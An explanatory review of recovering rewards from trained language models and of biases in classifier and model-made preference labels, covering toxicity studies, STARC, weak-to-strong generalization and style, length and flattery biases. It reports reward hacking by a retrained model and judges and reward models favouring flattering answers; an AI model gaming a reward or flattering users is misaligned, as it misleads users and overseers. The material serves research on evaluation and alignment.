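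Finally, they used the recovered reward to train the original 1B model again. With the reward from the first round, the model raised its measured reward by exploiting the reward's errors, which is called reward hacking. It answered prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And", which were neither toxic nor useful. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as in training against the classifier itself. A reward that predicts pairs fairly well can therefore still be unsafe to train on, though more data fixed the problem here. The limitations Bou and colleagues list include using a classifier in place of the truth and studying small to mid-sized models, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

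### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Accuracy on test pairs is a limited measure of recovery, because training a policy on a reward produces texts unlike those in the test. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure, standardised reward comparison, that compares the rewards themselves. It first removes differences that cannot change which policy is better. For single replies, these are constants added to the rewards of all answers to the same prompt. It then divides each reward by its overall size, so that doubling a reward has no effect, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

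The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a developer switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the recovered reward, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the distance. This loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. They also prove that when the distance is large, some switch of this kind causes a correspondingly large loss.

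Patel and colleagues use a simpler version. They subtract the average from each list of scores, divide each result by the sum of the absolute results, and add up the absolute differences between the two lists. The scores of 2, 1 and −1 used earlier become 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. A recovered reward of 1, 0 and −1 becomes 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which is a distance of 0.2. Swapping A and B gives a distance of 0.6, and reversing the sign of every score gives the maximum of 2.

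This version of STARC subtracts one average for the whole dataset, while the original removes a constant for each prompt, so this version can count harmless differences between prompts as errors. An appendix to the same paper gives another definition, the average squared error after the best rescaling, so the paper's STARC values should be treated with some caution.

### Training on the pairs that go wrong

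Patel and colleagues' method focuses on failures, which are pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. They add a second component to the reward, fitted only to failures and with stricter requirements than the first. One variant identifies failures from the reward's own margins, and another also uses toxicity labels. They apply both variants to the max-margin method and to a max-entropy method, whose loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. For each model, they use 20,000 pairs made from outputs before and after training against the s-nlp classifier.

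These are their results for Pythia-410M, where a lower STARC means a closer match to the classifier:

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures from toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Max-entropy, failures from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures from margins | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
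| Max-entropy, failures from margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' table, the variant with the lowest STARC distance from the classifier used toxicity labels, and its distance is 11% below that of the corresponding standard method. The two variants that find failures from margins instead have the largest distances, above both standard methods, and one of them has the best F1 and AUC. The paper's text conflicts with the table, because it says that the variant without toxicity labels achieves the lowest STARC and cuts the error by up to 24%. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, distances of 0.63 and 0.82 would correspond to correlations with the classifier of about 0.80 and 0.66.

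The reward with the best F1 is not the one closest to the classifier, but the table doesn't show that it corrected the classifier or moved closer to people's judgment. According to the caption, F1 and AUC come from held-out preference pairs, in which the trained model's text is the preferred one by definition. No person judged those pairs, so a high F1 shows only that the reward predicts these labels well.

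The log-ratio result for these pairs suggests why the learned reward can depart from the classifier. The ideal reward reflects every change that training made, including changes the classifier did not reward. In some pairs, the classifier may also have scored the untrained model's text higher. A method that fits such pairs closely gets better at recognising the trained model's writing but agrees less with the classifier. The published results are consistent with this explanation, but testing it would require the classifier's scores for both texts in each failure.

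The paper also includes a theorem that stricter requirements on failures leave fewer possible rewards. This is true if rewards that differ only in scale count as different. But scaling up the weights of a linear reward increases every margin by the same factor without changing how it ranks texts, so any reward that meets the ordinary margin on all pairs can be scaled up to meet a stricter one. In the max-margin case, the stricter requirements therefore rule out no additional rankings. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the remaining rewards are closer to the true one.

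Better evidence for the method comes from 10,000 Jigsaw comments. The max-entropy reward with failures found from margins classified 82.5% of them correctly, compared with 77.0% for the standard max-entropy reward. When a model with 360 million parameters was trained with a failure-aware reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with about 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the classifier itself. So the failure-aware reward is more useful for reducing toxicity, even though the version with the best F1 matches the classifier's scores less closely. Both findings can be true because a reward can get many fine distinctions wrong and still teach a model to avoid insults.

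### Where the classifier enters each study

| Study | Training the model | Making the pairs | Scoring the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Supplies the reward | Through the trained model's outputs, if the pairs contain them | Serves as a comparison; human Jigsaw labels decide accuracy |
| Bou and colleagues | Supplies the reward | Through the trained model's outputs, which always win | Validates the recovered reward on single texts |
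| Patel and colleagues | Supplies the reward | Through the trained model's outputs, which always win | Supplies the true scores for STARC; human Jigsaw labels serve as a separate test |

Agreement with the classifier is the right measure of whether a method can recover the classifier, but it doesn't measure whether the classifier was right. Only the Jigsaw tests therefore use judgments from outside the classifier, and these tests are less independent than they appear.

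Joselowitz and colleagues state that their classifier was trained on Jigsaw data. The s-nlp classifier in the other two studies was too. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) describes it as a RoBERTa model trained on the English parts of Jigsaw's 2018, 2019 and 2020 datasets, around two million examples. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021) reports training RoBERTa toxicity classifiers on about the same number of Jigsaw comments. Crowdworkers labeled the comments, according to *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023).

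The human-labelled test therefore comes from the same collection as the classifier's training data, and may include some of the same comments. A recovered reward that does well on Jigsaw comments has picked up something the classifier learned from Jigsaw's crowdworkers. If those workers often marked some harmless phrase as toxic, the classifier would probably have learned to do the same, the trained model would avoid the phrase, and the recovered reward would penalise it, all of which would count as correct on the test.

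Jigsaw's labels also contain obvious mistakes. The 2023 geometry paper lists comments full of obscene abuse that the training set marks as non-toxic. Some of a reward's apparent errors on this test may be labeling errors, which is another reason to give little weight to a lead of six comments.

Earlier work on toxicity took more care to separate the classifier that selects outputs from the one that evaluates them. The 2021 text-detoxification study split its Jigsaw data between two classifiers, one that chose among candidate rewrites and one that evaluated them. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered outputs with a separate classifier because it already used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, for evaluation. A second classifier protects against quirks of the first, but much less against errors that both learned from the same crowdworkers.

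### Recovering a known reward and verifying a model's values

The studies support a claim limited to small models trained against a known classifier. Comparing such a model's outputs with those of its starting policy can yield a reward that separates toxic from non-toxic text much as the classifier does, and that reduces toxicity when used for training. Bou's results for the 8B model are the best evidence that the reward separates text this way, and the retraining experiments are the best evidence that it reduces toxicity.

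The experiments do not show that the method can verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", as Bou and colleagues propose in their abstract. Nobody would have the true reward in a real audit, but these studies used it or related labels at several points, for instance to identify failures and to decide which recovered rewards were good. The prompts were also chosen to provoke toxicity, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered reward may miss the model's broader preferences.

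Even with perfect data, the recovered reward would still miss any behavior the trained model shares with its starting policy, because the log ratio compares the two and shared behavior cancels out. Suppose the starting policy already flattered its users and training against the toxicity classifier did not change that. Flattery would then be equally common in the winning and losing texts, so the recovered reward would neither favor nor penalize it. An auditor using that reward would see that the model avoids toxicity but would not detect the flattery.

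## Which scorer errors are copied and which are corrected

A learned reward can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model would reproduce the scorer's labels, including the mistakes. But a real reward model is trained on most pairs only once, has to fit thousands of them with shared patterns, and starts with knowledge of language that did not come from those labels. Whether it copies a mistake depends largely on whether the mistake follows a pattern it can easily learn.

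### Two scorers with the same error rate

Suppose two scorers each label 100,000 pairs and each gets 10% of them wrong.

The first scorer has a one-in-ten chance of mislabelling any pair, whatever the answers contain. In a large group of similar pairs, about 90% of the labels therefore favour the better answer. The fit then sets the reward difference near log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so the better answer still gets the higher reward, though the errors distort the size of the gap. Even in a group of 11 similar pairs, wrong labels outnumber right ones only about 3 times in 10,000.

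The second scorer gives lower scores to answers in one dialect. In 20% of the pairs, exactly one answer is in that dialect, and the scorer always picks the other. The dialect answer is better in half of those pairs, so again 10% of the labels are wrong. A reward that ranks answers by quality, but puts every dialect answer below all others, reproduces every label. It is therefore the best possible fit, and it is wrong on exactly the pairs that the scorer got wrong.

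| | Random errors | Dialect errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels that match the target | 90% | 90% |
| Best-fitting reward against new labels from the same scorer | 90% | 100% |
| Best-fitting reward against the target | 100% | 90% |

A developer who checked both rewards against new labels from their own scorers would choose the worse one.

Few scorer errors are random, because a classifier computes its score from the text and so makes the same mistake each time it scores the same answer. Whether a reward model copies a mistake depends on whether it can predict it. A different network may be unable to predict an error that comes from a quirk of the scorer's weights, but any language model can detect a dialect and so can learn an error tied to one. One reward model may therefore copy an error that another averages away.

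### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The best-known evidence that learners can outdo their labels comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for the people. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling for the student. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

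PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

At 0, the student is no better than its supervisor. At 1, the weak labels have worked as well as true ones.

In an image-recognition test, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 4.1 of the 7.1 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 7.6 of 18.3 points, a PGR of 42%. The second student was more accurate despite its lower PGR because its gap was larger.

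The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst for reward modelling, on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

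The students also copied some of the supervisor's errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between student and supervisor, accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR, but finding the peak requires true labels.

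Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues therefore tried an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. For reward models, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

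These students had more knowledge than their supervisors. In many preference pipelines the scorer is the larger model, as when GPT-4 labels data for a much smaller reward model, so the student has less knowledge with which to correct the scorer's errors. Averaging over several of the scorer's answers can still help. *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled a large teacher's answers several times, treated an answer as correct if it made up more than 70% of the samples, and trained a reward on the resulting labels. It reports smaller students that surpassed their teachers on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample, but a wrong answer that the teacher gives 80% of the time passes the vote, and the reward is trained to treat it as correct.

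### Errors that the student can simulate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested how the type of error matters. Each supervisor was a linear classifier restricted to the first k internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. Each student could use more of these features, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The students improved little on their supervisors.

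The team then randomly flipped some of the true labels until their accuracy matched the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the team added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The students recovered to about the original supervisor's accuracy. The students had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own errors, as in the contrast between random flips and dialect.

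Other tests held the error rate constant and changed which examples were mislabeled. When the wrong labels were all on the longest examples, students fitted them much faster than they fitted a weak model's natural errors. When labels were flipped at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, the team put the supervisor's label in the prompt, so that students could easily copy it. Performance gap recovered (PGR) dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

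Preference labels are likely to contain errors that are easy to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If evaluators reward sycophancy, a simple rule explains a large share of their labels, so training strongly favors learning that rule.

### Later results for reward models

Burns and colleagues' figure of about 10% for reward models now looks too pessimistic for smaller gaps between supervisor and student. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on half of each dataset, had it relabel the other half with probabilities, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new labels. The small models had 1 billion parameters in the Llama family and 1.7 billion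 in the Qwen family.

With plain training, the student beat its supervisor on new examples from the same dataset in 9 of 12 cases. All six Llama students did so, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. They recovered 32% to 146% of the gap between their supervisor and the same model trained on the original labels, where a figure above 100% means that the student did better than that model. The Qwen students ranged from 3.1 points worse than their supervisor to 1.5 points better.

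Le and colleagues also tested each student on the other datasets in its category. The gain over the supervisor ranged from about zero to 5.8 points and was hard to predict from the student's gain on the dataset it was trained on. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 5.8 points on one helpfulness dataset and 0.6 on another. One trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data gained 3.1 points on that data and nothing on the RAIL dataset. Le and colleagues present this as a failure of transfer, and it is one compared with what better training data could achieve. On average, the students fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling on other datasets. But the weak labels caused only 1.2 of those points, and the rest would have remained with the original labels, so the difference between datasets accounted for more of the shortfall than the supervisor's mistakes.

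The proposed remedy penalises the student when its internal representation of an answer drifts from that of the original pretrained model. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, another helpfulness dataset, this raised the gain from 1.7 to 3.6 points on HelpSteer3 itself and from 1.5 to 8.2 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The corresponding Qwen student, however, ended up 2.6 points below its supervisor on the Anthropic data. Still, the results fit the idea that pretraining supplies the knowledge that corrects the labels, and that fitting weak labels too closely erodes it.

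"Correct" in this experiment means agreeing with the dataset's original labels. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so a student that beats its supervisor there has become better at predicting GPT-4's labels. Any systematic errors in those labels are counted as correct.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days adapting methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap (a PGR of 0.23), with a Qwen supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on the same problem recovered 97%, according to gentic.news in *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97*, but the winning method produced no statistically significant improvement on a production Claude Sonnet model. Computing PGR requires true labels, so the search for a better method relied on information that a developer with only a scorer would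 not have.

### Why a student may be unable to fit a mistake

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under a certain condition, a student corrects its teacher's mistakes. Their argument relies on neighbouring inputs, such as texts that paraphrase one another. Suppose the teacher is a scorer that mislabels one text but labels nine paraphrases of it correctly. A student that gives all ten the same label fits the scorer's labels best by choosing the correct one, which matches nine of the ten. To copy the mistake and still label the other nine correctly, the student would have to treat the mislabelled text differently from its paraphrases.

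The theorem looks at examples that share the same true class. It uses four quantities:

- α is the share of these examples that the teacher mislabels.
- e is the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher.
- ρ is the share for which the student gives some neighbour a different label.
- c, the expansion, measures how well the correctly labelled and the mislabelled examples are connected. With a c of 0.9, any large enough relevant set containing a share s of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among more than 0.9s of the mislabelled ones.

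If the student fits the labels fairly well and is consistent on most examples, then

student's true error ≤ e + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

Without any knowledge of neighbours, the best upper bound on the student's error is e + α, its rate of disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's error rate. If both rates are 10%, this bound allows an error of 20%, which is worse than the teacher's. If the student is also perfectly consistent across neighbours and c is 0.9, the theorem lowers the bound to 6.5%, so the student must have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A student that copied every label would have an e of 0, but the theorem would not apply to it because it would label many neighbours differently.

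This mechanism does not correct the dialect errors. A paraphrase in the same dialect gets the same wrong label, so mislabelled pairs mostly have mislabelled neighbours and c is low. To correct these errors, the student would have to treat a dialect answer and its standard-language version as equivalent.

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on film reviews. Their teacher labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. The student they trained was a linear classifier on a pretrained model's sentence representations, which can't isolate two words so easily. This student corrected the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but kept them on positive ones. Among truly negative reviews that the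 rule covered, the teacher's error was 11% and the student's was 4%, with a measured expansion of 0.85. Among truly positive ones, the teacher's error was 33% and the student's was 35%, with an expansion of 0.50.

A student may also correct mistakes that it could represent perfectly. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyse linear classifiers on idealised random features. Their teacher is barely better than guessing. It has picked up a faint trace of the true rule, along with errors spread thinly over a huge number of irrelevant features. The true rule is more prominent in the student's features, so as weak labels accumulate, the student picks up the trace faster than it picks up the errors. Its accuracy is

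1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

where λ is the ratio of true signal to error in what it has learned. A λ of 0.1 gives 53%, a λ of 1 gives 75%, and a λ of 10 gives 97%.

Wu and Sahai prove that, as the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if the number of weak labels is above a certain threshold and 50% if it is below. They also expect, but haven't proved, that the student will imitate the teacher when the labels far outnumber the features, or when the teacher's errors lie along a direction that is fairly prominent in the student's features. Extra labels from the same scorer could therefore help at first and do harm later, much as accuracy rose and then fell in the OpenAI experiments.

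Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of linear student, whose expected squared error is

A + (the part of the scorer's error that the student can represent)

A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student copies all of the scorer's error that its features can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the larger error. A developer therefore can't tell from a scorer's accuracy alone how good the learned reward will be.

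### An early test with toxicity labels

*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) describes a related test with classifier labels, run before the term weak-to-strong generalization existed. The data came from Civil Comments, a collection of almost two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The researchers trained nine classifiers on part of it and averaged their outputs to label 878,620 other comments. They kept the human labels on another 46,232 comments, then trained new toxicity models on the combined set in several ways.

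A model trained only on the human labels had an AUC of 94.2% to 94.3%, as did a model trained on the human and classifier labels without distinguishing them. Training on both and then on the human labels alone raised the AUC to 94.9%. The classifier's labels had an AUC of about 96%, higher than any of the new models. This isn't surprising, since the classifier and the new models were built on the same pretrained model, BERT, and the new models had little information that the classifier lacked.

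The team also measured bias against 13 identity groups. They compared harmless comments that mention a group with harmless comments that don't, and counted how often each model rated the first kind as more toxic. An unbiased model would do this half the time. Every model did it between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, including those with the best AUC. The model trained only on human labels was the least biased, but only slightly, so most of the bias can't have come from the classifier's labels. Training on human labels at the end improved average accuracy but left this bias almost unchanged.

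### Preferences inherited from the base model

The pretrained knowledge that lets a reward model depart from its labels also brings biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave them to versions of "Freedom".

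The team used 54 prompts, half framed positively and half negatively, for instance by asking for the worst thing ever. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", which psychologists group under agency. Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, grouped under communion. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any reward training, and even before instruction tuning.

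To rule out other explanations, the team trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. On another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many.

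The two models were trained on the same labels, so the labels can't explain why they differ. One-word answers to grand questions are rare in preference data, so the labels barely constrain how the models score them, and the base model's habits shape the scores instead. Two developers can therefore train on the same labels from the same scorer and get rewards with different values. The result doesn't show that a reward model ignores clear labels on typical pairs.

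A finding by Christian and colleagues also complicates the remedy that Le and colleagues propose. They looked at two public reward models whose training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Both models still showed a striking gap between agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Christian and colleagues suspect that this term helped the gap persist, but they did not test its effect separately. If they are right, keeping a reward model close to its pretrained state preserves both the knowledge that corrects a scorer's errors and the biases that came with it.

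### Telling a correction from a new error

Suppose a scorer agrees with the target on 85% of pairs, and the learned reward disagrees with the scorer on 12%. On each of those disagreements, one of the two is right. If the reward is right on 10 of those 12 percentage points, its accuracy is 93%. If it is right on only 2, its accuracy is 77%. The scorer's labels are the same in both cases. In the toxicity study by Joselowitz and colleagues, when the recovered reward and the classifier disagreed, only the human labels could show which was right.

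Li and Cai prove that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data can show whether a student has corrected a supervisor's error or lost part of the truth. They construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisors and students, where only the truth differs. The student drops one component of the first supervisor's judgment because its features can't represent it. In one case that component was an error, and the squared error falls from 11.25 to 8.25. In the other it was part of the truth, and the squared error rises from 3.25 to 4.25. Any procedure that uses only the inputs and the supervisors' outputs must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

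A student model can sometimes identify its best supervisor without being told how accurate each one is. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a student that learned how much weight to give each of several weak models usually gave the most to the best one. But the researchers needed true labels to know which one was best. Similarly, when a learned reward disagrees with its scorer, a developer needs labels whose errors are independent of the scorer's to tell whether the reward has moved towards the target or towards its base model's existing tendencies.

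## Style, length and dialect biases in labels made by models

Having a scorer relabel comparisons that people have already judged can show what it adds to preference labels. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* in October 2026, using 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers to their question. The team gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same prompts and answers and asked it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it mattered, creativity. Gemini's choice matched the visitor's in 68.12% of the pairs.

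How good Gemini's agreement with the visitors' votes is depends on how much the visitors agree with one another. If they split 80 to 20 on every pair, two visitors would cast the same vote 68% of the time, and Gemini, at 68%, would match a visitor's vote as often as another visitor would. But a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match 80% of the votes. At 68%, Gemini would be picking the minority's choice on about one pair in five.

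### Reward models trained on human and machine labels

Driss and colleagues then trained reward models with half a billion parameters on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels, and on the two sets combined. They used more Gemini labels because developers can usually afford far more machine labels than human ones. They tested the models on 547 other Arena votes on specialist questions. Human labels alone gave the lowest loss, Gemini labels alone gave the highest, and adding the Gemini labels to the human ones brought no benefit.

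The test favours the human labels in one respect, because the training votes and the test votes came from the same website. A reward that has learned Arena visitors' taste for long answers scores better on the test as a result. The loss also penalises overconfidence. If Gemini's choices are more consistent than visitors' votes, a reward trained on Gemini's choices will predict wide margins and score badly where visitors' votes are divided, even when it ranks the answers correctly. Part of the gap may therefore come from the size of the reward differences rather than from how the rewards rank the answers.

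Reweighting the training pairs improved the result. Each pair starts with a weight of 1. The team trains the reward for a while, calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the loss on 3,000 separate specialist comparisons with human labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. With the learned weights, Gemini's labels alone came much closer to the human labels, and the combined set gave the best reward. Many of the machine labels were therefore useful, but identifying them required the 3,000 human labels.

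Driss and colleagues also prove a version of this for an idealised linear model in which half the labels contain a small error tied to an irrelevant feature. Ordinary training keeps part of the error no matter how much data it uses, even if some fine-tuning on correct labels follows. An ideal search for the best subset of the data removes the error. The proof requires that the data contain enough correct labels.

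Human labels can fail in the same way when the target changes. A reward trained on all 155,577 Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding comparisons labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answer. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693. Reweighting lowered the reward's loss to 0.557.

Even a reward model trained on human labels can agree with a model judge when the judge disagrees with those labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied an open reward model whose training data included Anthropic's 160,800 human-labelled pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. On 26% of those pairs, the trained model still gave the higher reward to the answer people had rejected. The team also had GPT-4 Turbo describe every answer, and derived preferences from the descriptions. These preferences matched the human labels on 86% of the pairs that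 the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on this data, but on only 34% of the pairs that it ranked wrongly both times.

Some of those human labels are probably mistakes, since Revel and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to noisy or ambiguous entries. Shared tendencies from pretraining could explain the rest. Either way, the two independently trained models differed from the human labels in the same cases, so a reward's agreement with a judge does not prove that it copied the judge.

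### Length and formatting

A bias in a learned reward is an artifact of the scorer only if human labels lack it or have less of it. Human labels often have strong length and formatting biases. In Driss and colleagues' Arena data, the shorter answer won only 40.3% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers in one dataset with human labels and two with GPT-4 labels. The GPT-4 datasets were UltraFeedback and one from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares various models' answers with its own.

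| Labels | Words, preferred / rejected | With bold text | With lists | With emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Arena) | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 0.7% / 0.6% |
| GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 1.4% |
| GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 1.1% / 1.0% |

On AlpacaEval, the answers GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer than the ones it rejected, compared with 20% for the human labels, and they contained bold text more than twice as often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically favors these features more strongly than people do. Their UltraFeedback figures don't fit that conclusion well, since the preferred answers there were only 13% longer. The researchers suggest that format had less influence in UltraFeedback because each quality was scored separately.

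The datasets also contain different answers. If the stronger models on AlpacaEval write longer answers with more bold text, a judge that scored only quality would produce the same pattern.

To separate format from quality, the team removed one formatting feature from answers that had it and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% and the version with a list 75.75%, counting ties as half. These figures show that the model isn't indifferent to format, but no people judged the pairs, so they don't show that its preferences differ from people's. They also don't measure how strong the preferences are, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for bold text decides the pair.

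Reward models trained on GPT-4's labels may learn the same preference. The team trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs, starting from Llama 3 8B, and it chose bold text in 89% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. But the implied reward of Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback labels, chose bold text in only 37.5% and lists in 50%. GPT-4 supplied the labels in both cases, so the difference must come from the starting model, the selection of pairs or the training method.

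A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very few pairs. Zhang and colleagues deleted every UltraFeedback pair that contained the format and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added matched pairs and always labeled the formatted version as the winner.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
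| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The team began with 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The slight lean towards bold text in the first row can't have come from labels about bold text, because none were left. It probably came from the Llama model that the reward started from.

However, the deletion made the bias easier to create. No remaining pair had a list in the losing answer, so no label contradicted the added ones. The two answers in each added pair also differed only in format, so format was all the reward could learn from them. A few hundred biased labels would have less effect in an ordinary dataset.

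The team then had these reward models label a Llama model's own answers and trained the Llama model on the labels with DPO. After training, it used more bold text and more lists, even when the reward model came from the cleaned data. Reward models biased towards a format generally increased this effect. Methods that keep collecting labels on the policy's newest answers amplified the bias more than a single round of DPO.

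One remedy, deleting all formatted answers, removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on the difficult chat section of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by splitting the reward into two parts during training, one for whatever correlates with formatting, and scoring answers with only the other part. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, and accuracy on the same section was 72.5%.

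### Vagueness, jargon and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also asked people to judge matched pairs of answers. They studied length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, meaning excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to add it, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions had the model's writing style. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference data, disagreed with the majority's choice in 39.4% of cases on average.

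Disagreement rates varied widely around the average. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, because the models chose the vague or technical version much more often than people did. They disagreed only 12.6% of the time on list structure. Both the models and people chose the structured version in about nine cases out of ten, so this strong bias is not an artifact of the models.

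Three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. But the reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They describe the labels as human, but Skywork combines several datasets, and some of its labels are not people's judgments. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the losing answers in one of these datasets, OffsetBias, are generated texts that look good but contain deliberate errors. The bias towards structure and jargon in the training data therefore does not necessarily come from people.

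A win rate of 54.4% is also a weak preference compared with the models' own. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. This can happen even when the labels are correct. If experts' answers are better and also contain more technical terms, correct labels will favour jargon, and a reward may learn the terms instead of the expertise. When an answer is rewritten to add the terms without the expertise, people have no reason to prefer it, but such a reward still scores it higher.

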